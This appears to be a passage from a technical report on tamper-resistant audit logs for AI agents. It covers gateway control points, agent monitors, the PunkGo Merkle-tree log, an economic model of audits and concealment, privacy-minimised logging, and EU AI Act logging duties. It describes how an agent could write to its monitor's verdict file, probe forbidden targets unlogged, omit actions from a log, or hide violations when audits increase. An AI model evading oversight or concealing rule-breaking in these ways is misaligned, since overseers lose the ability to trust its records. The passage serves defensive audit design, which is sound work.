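An attacker who takes over the gateway can falsify the record without relying on a bug. They can let an operation through and record nothing, or record that the gateway refused it.

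A control point can also block actions reliably but store its records insecurely. Claude Code and Codex CLI can each use a second model to approve or block the agent's actions. Li and colleagues replayed five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, to both monitors, and the action was blocked in all ten combinations. But Codex CLI's monitor stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write to, so although the tests show that these failures don't let an action through, they give an auditor no reason to trust the stored verdict.

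The obvious alternative, a separate logger, would store "m.ortiz" too if the gateway sent it the entries. If it monitored operations from the kernel instead, it wouldn't receive the rule or the approver's name, and it might have nothing to record when a call is refused.

A separate logger also adds work, because someone has to install, update and protect it. The monitor that Pirch and colleagues built to check their attacks is a small example. It used eBPF to record what each agent actually did. Monitors of this kind normally attach to one process, so it could have missed the agent's child processes and anything the agent ran in Docker containers. The researchers had to add filters to follow both.

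Anderson's requirement that the control point be small enough to verify gives some support to keeping the record elsewhere, since logging code makes the control point larger. But Pirch and colleagues point out that moving functions out of an agent's core improves security only if the new components have fewer privileges and their interactions with the core are controlled. Otherwise, the complexity has just moved. A log server that can add entries but can't edit them or approve anything would meet that test, while a second program with full administrator rights wouldn't.

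The control point should therefore write the decision record, because it has the information, but a different machine should store it under a different key. Separate storage doesn't correct the "m.ortiz" entry, so for the most harmful operations the auditor also needs evidence from a component that the control point can't influence, even if that evidence is less detailed. Both research teams relied on such evidence themselves. Pirch and colleagues used their monitor to decide whether an attack had succeeded, and Li and colleagues inspected the container after each run.

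### PunkGo

PunkGo, which Zhang published in February 2026, shows how some of these protections work. It is meant for people who run agents on their own computers, where no company keeps a central log. PunkGo is an ordinary program that runs above the operating system, although Zhang calls it a kernel. It is the only component that may write to the log, and it has no command for changing or deleting an entry.

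An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which handles it in seven steps:

1. It checks that the agent may perform this type of action on this target.
2. It works out the cost in "energy", a budget that limits how much each agent can do.
3. It reserves that amount.
4. It checks the format of the submitted data.
5. It charges the agent's budget.
6. It adds the entry to the log.
7. It returns a receipt with the entry's identifier, position and hash.

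The receipt comes from PunkGo, so it helps someone find the entry later but isn't independent evidence that the action took place.

#### A tree of hashes

Instead of a chain, PunkGo uses a Merkle tree. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure. The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries:

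```
                 root = H(a ‖ b)
                /               \
       a = H(h1 ‖ h2)      b = H(h3 ‖ h4)
         /       \           /       \
        h1       h2         h3       h4
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, PunkGo supplies the entry and the hashes h4 and a. An auditor computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with a root obtained earlier. The auditor doesn't need entries 1, 2 or 4. With a chain, the auditor would have to work through the entries one by one.

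The saving grows with the log. For 10,000 entries, the proof contains 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. A second kind of proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can use this proof to check whether any of yesterday's entries were rewritten or removed from the end.

Zhang measured PunkGo on a desktop computer with a 20-core Intel processor:

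| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to check and record a read | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Median time to check and record a change or a command | 1.3 milliseconds |
| Actions per second, one after another | 392 to 450 |
| Proof for one entry in a log of 1,000 | 320 bytes, produced in 1.4 milliseconds |
| Proof for one entry in a log of 10,000 | 448 bytes, produced in 19 milliseconds |

These figures don't quite match, because at 1.3 milliseconds per change, PunkGo should manage more than 700 changes per second. This is probably because it reloads all the stored hashes whenever it adds an entry, so it slows down as the log grows. The timing test used about 200 actions, while the throughput tests produced around 2,000. The same slowdown made a planned test with 100,000 entries impractical. Zhang considers the problem fixable and expects one person's agents to perform at most a few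 thousand actions a day, which PunkGo can already handle.

#### Limits of the design

To test the protection against tampering, Zhang recorded five actions, then bypassed PunkGo and edited the third entry in the database. The proof for that entry no longer matched the original root. This check works only if the original root is still available. Someone with administrator rights could stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the whole tree. Zhang's design deliberately doesn't cover this attacker, but Zhang suggests later adding secure hardware and publishing the root outside the machine. PunkGo can export signed roots but doesn't yet publish them.

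On a personal computer, the owner usually has administrator rights, so PunkGo's log gives a third party only weak evidence about the owner. It can still give the owner good evidence about an agent that lacks those rights.

The log also omits most refusals. In another test, Zhang submitted 15 permitted actions and five outside the agent's limits. PunkGo recorded all 15 and none of the five. The omission is deliberate, and Zhang considers the log complete if it records every permitted action that the agent has enough energy for. The log does record requests held for a person's approval, including any that the person rejects.

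Zhang argues that leaving out refusals is acceptable because every attempt uses energy, which discourages an agent from testing its limits. The seven steps don't support this, because PunkGo rejects a forbidden action in step 1, before it reserves any energy in step 3. An agent loses 20% of the reserved energy when a person rejects a held request, but a plain refusal uses none. An agent could therefore try one forbidden target after another without using up its budget or leaving an entry. Zhang mentions recording refusals as an optional extension, which an operator who wants an audit trail should choose.

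A larger gap is that PunkGo doesn't run commands or edit files itself. The agent does that and submits the details, and Zhang relies on the agent's environment to confine it. If the agent runs a command and submits nothing, the record has no entry for it. If the agent makes a forbidden change and reports it, PunkGo rejects the report, and there is still no entry. PunkGo protects existing entries fairly well, but it needs a separate control point to make sure every operation produces one.

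### Gans and Holden on audits and concealment

Protecting the record may also affect what the agent does. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden analysed this in an October 2026 working paper, summarised in Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. Their result is theoretical and was not tested on real agents.

Gans and Holden model a provider and an agent. The provider decides what the agent is rewarded for and when to audit it. The agent either stays within its authority or breaks the rules, and if it breaks them, it can also spend effort on avoiding detection. In their model, a higher chance of an audit deters some types of agent from breaking the rules but gives the rest a stronger reason to hide what they did.

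A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose the penalty for a detected violation is 1,000 points. An agent can spend 12 points on concealment, which leaves an audit with only a one in ten chance of finding the evidence. The expected cost of breaking the rules is then:

| Chance of an audit | Cost without concealment | Cost with concealment | An agent that gains 12 points | An agent that gains 30 points |
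|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 12 + 1 = 13 | Breaks the rules openly | Breaks the rules openly |
| 2% | 20 | 12 + 2 = 14 | Complies | Breaks the rules and hides it |

Doubling the audits stops one of the two agents from committing violations. The other starts to hide its violation, so the chance of catching it falls from 1% to 0.2%. The expected number of detected violations falls to a tenth of what it was, although half the violations remain. Someone who counted only detected violations might conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

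According to Market Business News, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions. Some evidence of a violation must survive attempts to conceal it. The agent must not learn before it acts whether the provider will audit it. The provider must also be able to build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective.

Only the first condition depends on the log. If concealment in the example always failed, the provider could keep the audit rate at 2%, raise the penalty to 2,000 points and deter both agents, because the expected penalty would be 40 points. If 12 points of effort erased all the evidence, an agent would lose only those 12 points by breaking the rules, whatever the penalty, and the agent that gains 30 would always do it. A hash held by an outside witness or a receipt held by another company is useful in this model because the agent can't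 easily erase it.

Gans and Holden also consider a task that can't be completed. If the agent gets credit only for finishing, and the worst consequence of a violation is losing that credit, an unauthorised attempt can be more attractive than stopping. Giving the agent some credit for recognising that it should stop makes stopping more attractive.

It is uncertain how far the model applies to real agents, because it assumes an agent that responds to expected penalties. A language model may break a rule because of a planted instruction or a misunderstanding, and no penalty in its objective would deter it at that moment. The advice to keep evidence out of the agent's reach doesn't depend on that assumption, since an auditor needs surviving evidence regardless of why the agent broke the rule.

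*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar requirement from a model of the Hugging Face incident in which many agents share what they discover. It calls for a record that stays out of an agent's reach whatever that agent discovers. In July, the agents' discoveries repeatedly kept this requirement from being met. The paper also identifies a weakness in relying only on the possibility of detection. Its simulated agents don't learn, but real agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would come to expect no detection. A provider would therefore sometimes have to catch a violation and let the other agents find out.

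## How much must the log hold, and how much may it hold?

A control point that checks emails reads recipients, subject lines and sometimes whole messages. One that checks payments reads names and account numbers. If the control point copies each request into a hash-chained log, the operator can't delete a person's name without breaking the chain. The log is kept for auditors, so the operator will also give them copies of this personal data.

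*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) finds a fault in each of the usual remedies. If the control point blacks out sensitive values before it writes an entry, an auditor can't tell what it removed. If the agent's program hashes every value first, the control point can't apply a rule such as "no email outside the company". If the entries are encrypted, whoever holds the key, often the organisation under audit, can still read everything.

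Oswal's own design starts from the minimum each job needs. A control point needs only the recipient's domain, the part of the address after the @, to apply the rule about outside email. The log needs to hold only a digest, or hash, of a request for an auditor to confirm it later.

### Three classes of field

In this design, a piece of code called the client runs inside the agent's program. Before each operation it asks a control point on another machine for a decision, and it reduces the request before sending it. It handles every input to a tool as a separate field, because one request can mix harmless and sensitive ones. Each field belongs to one of three classes:

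- A *policy* field may matter to a rule and identifies nobody, such as the size of an email. The client sends it unchanged.
- A *derived* field matters to a rule but identifies a person or a record, such as the recipient's address. The client sends a reduced value instead.
- A *payload* field has no legitimate use in a rule, such as the subject line. The client sends nothing.

Five functions produce the reduced values. They return the email domain, the host name of a web service, the path of a web address with its identifiers replaced, the folder that contains a file, and whether a payee is on an approved list. The payee function reveals least, since it returns only yes or no. The host name can reveal a lot. A call to a specialist medical service suggests something about a patient even without the patient's name. Oswal has no remedy for this, because a rule about which services an agent may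 use can't work without the host name.

If nobody has classified a field, the client treats it as payload. Forgetting to classify a field may therefore stop a rule from working, but it can't cause a leak.

Oswal classified 19 fields from five types of operation. Eleven went through unchanged, six in reduced form and two not at all, so eight (42%) never left the agent's program in their original form. The fields came from the developers' own sample rules, and the system runs only in a few private pilots. The figures show how the classification works, but another organisation's rules might require more fields to go through in full, or a fourth class.

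### One email request

Oswal traces a request to send an email about a patient:

| Field | In the agent's program | Class | Sent to the control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Jane.Doe@Customer.COM | derived | customer.com |
| Subject | patient 778812 discharge summary | payload | nothing |
| Body size | 2,048 bytes | policy | 2,048 bytes |
| Attachments | the hashes of two files | derived | 2 |

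The client computes a digest of the full request, as the agent wrote it, before reducing the fields. It also computes a digest of the classification table it used. The control point compares this second digest with one of its own table, so that a client with an outdated table shows up in the log. The control point then applies its rules to the three values it received. The log entry contains the type of operation, the decision, the rule that matched and both digests.

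Suppose an auditor asks six months later whether this email concerned patient 778812. If the hospital kept a copy of the request outside the log, the auditor can compute the copy's digest and compare it with the one in the log. Without a copy, the auditor can't recover the subject line from the digest.

The digest in the example also does not cover the email's text, because the request includes the size of the body but not its content. Two different messages of 2,048 bytes with the same recipient, subject and attachments would have the same digest. An operator who wants evidence of the text has to add a hash of the body to the request.

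A digest can also leak what it is meant to hide. Suppose a hospital sends many emails without attachments to one known address, all with subjects of the form "patient … discharge summary". A six-digit patient number has a million possible values, so anyone with the log could hash the request for each one and see which digest matches. An ordinary computer can do this in about a second. In Oswal's example the attachments prevent this, because a guesser would also need the files' hashes. Adding a long random number to each request before hashing it would protect emails without attachments, though the auditor would then need that number too.

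To repeat the control point's decision, an auditor needs the three values it received. Oswal's list of the entry's contents omits them, but elsewhere in the paper Oswal warns that a reclassified subject line would enter the log, which implies that the log does store the values.

### Changing the classes later

The client computes the digest from the full request before it applies the table, so the same calculation verifies every entry even if an operator later reclassifies a field. Suppose that in March a hospital decides to check subject lines, and moves the subject from payload to policy. If the digest covered only the values sent to the control point, it would cover three fields before March and four afterwards. To verify an old entry, an auditor would need the table that applied on that date, and an attacker could interfere with the check by altering the table. Because the digest doesn't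 depend on the table, Oswal's team was able to add the reduction step to a system whose log already had entries, and the old entries still passed verification.

An easily changed table is also a risk. From March on, every subject line goes to the control point and into the log. No alert goes off, because nobody has changed a rule and the control point has refused nothing. Oswal points out that a control point which refuses everything it hasn't been told to allow gives no protection here. As a safeguard, the design lets the customer set a limit inside the agent's program, which can only hold back fields that the table would release. The limit is off by default, so it protects only customers who know to turn it on.

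### Trust in the client

Only the client has the full request, so the control point has to accept the digest the client reports. A dishonest client could send the digest of an invented request. Oswal gives several reasons to tolerate this. The client proves its identity with a credential tied to its program, so the entry at least shows who made the claim. A customer can keep the original requests and check the digests. Oswal also argues that a client that forged a digest would be falsifying evidence about itself. This argument is weak, because a company whose agent has leaked patient data may well want that evidence to be false.

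The client also supplies the reduced values, which weakens enforcement as well as the record. The control point returns its decision to the agent, which then goes ahead or stops. An attacker who controlled the agent's program could report the domain "customer.com" and send the email to a competitor. Oswal acknowledges that the design doesn't protect against this. By Anderson's reasoning, the client is part of the enforcement mechanism, so it would have to be tamper-proof too. A gateway that forwards the email itself can check the real address, but only by reading it. An operator therefore must choose between a control point that holds less personal data and one that depends less on the agent's program.

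Oswal suggests that a zero-knowledge proof could narrow this gap. The client could prove to the control point that "customer.com" was correctly derived from the request behind the digest, without revealing the request. Nobody has built this for the design, partly because operations on text take a lot of computation to prove and the agent is waiting for an answer. The proof also wouldn't show that the agent sent the email it described, because that would require a receipt from the mail server.

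The control point takes the entry's definition of the operation, including its list of fields and their classes, from its own registry, never from the client. It rejects any request that contains an unexpected field. If a client could supply the definition, it could put a false one in a signed log, and no auditor could detect it.

### The path that kept its identifier

Oswal reports a failure in a function that reduces the detail in a file's path. The first version replaced any part of the path that looked like an identifier, such as a plain number, but kept the file's name. The developers had tested it and thought it worked, but it left their own sample, "patient-record-778812", unchanged because it didn't recognise a number attached to ordinary words.

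A test caught the mistake because it searched the whole output for the patient's number. A test that checked only the fields where the number didn't belong would have passed, because the number appeared where a correct value should be. The developers then changed the function to drop the last part of the path. For a record in a patient's folder, the control point now receives "/data/patients/{id}/".

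The file's extension is removed along with its name, so nobody can write a rule that lets an agent read only spreadsheets in that folder. The reduced path still shows that the file belonged to a patient. The similar function for web addresses also keeps any part that looks like an ordinary word, so a username would remain. Oswal concludes that dropping a whole part is safer than trying to clean it.

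When the log omits the file name, an auditor loses important information. In the earlier example of payroll.xlsx and merger-notes.docx, the auditor had to know which confidential file the agent had read. If the log held only the folder and a digest, an auditor with a copy of the request could check whether the file was payroll.xlsx, but couldn't use the log to list the files the agent had read.

### What EU law requires

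The main logging requirements in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) apply to high-risk systems. These are mostly safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing between job applicants. An agent that ranks applicants would therefore probably count as high-risk, while one that books meetings normally would not.

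According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The recording must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider monitor the system after its sale;
- helping deployers, the organisations that use the system, monitor its operation.

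The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

The European Union's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty for the logs they control. So if a provider sells a hiring agent and a company runs it behind its own gateway, the company is mainly responsible for the gateway's log.

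Articles 12 and 19 of the European Union's AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The original date for Annex III was August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for its changes.

Data protection law, by contrast, restricts what the log may hold. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include data a company must keep by law. Oswal observes that the duty to minimise comes without instructions.

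The two laws conflict less than they appear to. The six-month minimum is subject to other law, in particular the European Union's law on personal data. The minimum also applies to logs, and Article 12 doesn't require every log entry to contain the text of an email. An operator can keep an entry for six months without the email's subject line if the purposes in Article 12 don't require it. Those purposes sometimes do require personal data, as in the biometric rule, where the input that led to a match may be a picture of someone's face.

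### Would a log of decisions meet Article 12?

A log of only the control point's decisions would clearly not be enough for remote biometric identification, because it would lack the matching input. For other high-risk systems, whether such a log is enough depends on what could go wrong.

Suppose a company uses an agent to rank 400 applicants. The control point allows it to read 400 applications and write 400 scores, and logs 800 approvals. Those entries would be the same whether the agent ranked the applicants fairly or gave everyone over the age of 50 a low score. Unfair ranking is the main risk of this system, and to detect it the company would need the scores, the version of the model and enough of each application to compare similar candidates. Some of that may already be in its applicant database, and the log could refer to it there.

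A log of decisions comes closer to being sufficient for a system whose main risk is a forbidden operation, but an approval still doesn't show whether the operation succeeded. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an outline by the German electrical engineering association, reports that the draft international standard on logging calls for error codes, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. These details belong in a record of outcomes.

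A log of decisions alone would probably fail Article 12 for most high-risk agents, because the article requires traceability of the system's functioning, which is broader than its permissions. A provider could argue that decisions are all that matters for a particular product, since the system must be capable of recording relevant events and the level of traceability need only suit the system's purpose. That argument might succeed for a narrow tool. No authority has had to rule on it, because the duties don't apply yet.

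### Standards and drafts

VDE outlines a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on logging by AI systems. The draft describes three occasions for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It doesn't prescribe one format, and providers are meant to use their own risk management to decide which events matter. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a final draft and notes that it is designed for use with a risk management system.

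A European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international standard. The German standards body DIN lists a draft edition dated July 2026, subtitled "Logging", in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the European standard is in force under the Act, providers that follow it can presume that they meet the corresponding duties. In June, Smith reported that neither standard was final. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* gives the international one a 2026 date but still lists the German version as a project.

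*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more concrete format. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF listed the March version of this one as an individual's document that no working group had adopted. The August version expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

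Sharif's format requires each entry to show whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, and a refusal must be recorded before the action could have run. The format bans raw inputs and outputs. An entry for a tool call contains the tool's name and a hash of its inputs, and an operator who wants the originals has to store them in a separate system. As in Oswal's design, the recorder computes a digest before removing anything, but Sharif's format lacks Oswal's field for a reduced value such as an email domain. An auditor therefore couldn't check a rule about outside email from the standard fields alone, though an operator could add a field for the domain.

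If someone exercises the right to erasure, the operator replaces the entry with a "tombstone". The tombstone keeps the entry's number and time, gives the reason for the deletion, and stores the original's hash so that a verifier can accept the gap in the chain. But a retained signature no longer matches the new contents. Anyone with permission to create tombstones could also erase an incriminating entry and give data protection as the reason. The deletion would be visible, but the evidence would be gone, so somebody other than the agent's operator should have to approve the deletion. The tombstone may also keep the digest of the erased content, although the draft tells operators to look for personal data "even in hashed form".

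Sharif's account of the law needs checking against the original texts. It places the six-month minimum in Article 12, which is actually in Article 19. It treats the minimum contents for biometric systems as if they applied to every high-risk agent, and still gives August 2026 as the starting date. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, but both are about logging. A product that follows the draft doesn't automatically comply with the Act.

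Other IETF drafts focus on who vouches for the record. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, and the agent has no access to the signing key. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines existing IETF methods for proving where a record came from and when it existed. It also proposes that records track changes in an agent's permissions, across several organisations if necessary.

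OpenTelemetry, the standard for traces, has conventions for generative AI that set the names of fields such as the model, the tool and the call's identifier. In late 2025 these conventions were still under development, and by default they left out messages, tool inputs and tool results. An operator could choose to include this content in the trace, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. The default helps protect privacy, but an operator who relies on it for an audit may be able to see which tool the agent used but not what the agent did with it.

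The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest statement of agreement, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents makes auditability one of ten principles, separate from traceable identity and legibility, and notes that the practices behind the principles differ in maturity. The consensus is a scientific document without legal force, so it supports keeping an audit trail but doesn't settle what one must contain.

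### Storage and retention

Sharif estimates that a log entry with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, and each call produces a decision record and an outcome record of 1 kilobyte each. Suppose also that the tool's inputs and result average 20 kilobytes per call, and that the text the model reads before each call averages 400 kilobytes, or about 100,000 tokens.

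| Contents of the log | Per day | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short entries per call | 20 MB | 3.7 GB | 7.3 GB |
| The same, with the tool's inputs and result | 220 MB | 40 GB | 80 GB |
| The same, with the model's full input | 4.2 GB | 770 GB | 1.5 TB |

Storing full contents makes the log 11 times as large in the second row and about 200 times as large in the third. Much of the third row is repetition, because an agent's program usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at each step. A log that stored each piece once and referred back to it would be much smaller. Compression also helps. Sharif expects it to shrink archived entries to between a fifth and a tenth of their size, but that looks optimistic for entries that consist largely of hashes, which compress poorly because their characters are effectively random.

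Even the largest log in the table fits on an ordinary disk, so storage cost is a poor reason for a company of this size to leave contents out. A better reason is that the log in the third row contains every document, message and customer record that the agents read that year.

Keeping too little, or keeping it too briefly, also causes trouble. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigations into employees' unapproved use of AI tools. The first evidence to disappear is usually the firewall's record of connections to AI services, because new entries soon overwrite old ones. Some companies take three days to discover that they can't find a log or never stored it. An operator can discover such gaps before an incident by retrieving a few old entries now and then.

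The Services Australia case gives some idea of how long to keep logs. If the log had been kept for 90 days, the agency would have had one week to save the evidence after OpenAI's email. Six months would have been ample. Sharif recommends a year for high-risk systems, to allow for audits and slow investigations. According to VDE's summary, the draft international standard would have operators keep logs long-term only if they need them for legal or regulatory purposes.

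An operator can keep different parts of the log for different periods. In the example above, short entries kept for a year take up 7.3 GB, and tool inputs and results kept for 90 days take up another 18 GB. If the contents are in a separate store, the operator can delete them on schedule, or erase one person's data on request, without changing the chain. The digest in each entry still lets an auditor check any copy that survives. When the operator learns of an incident, it has to suspend deletion at once, because the contents that explain the incident may be due for deletion that week.

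The operator can also delete old entries from the beginning of the chain, keeping the hash of the last deleted entry so that the verifier can start checking from that hash. An outside witness should receive the hash before the deletion. Otherwise, the operator could delete inconvenient entries and claim that the log had always started where it now does.
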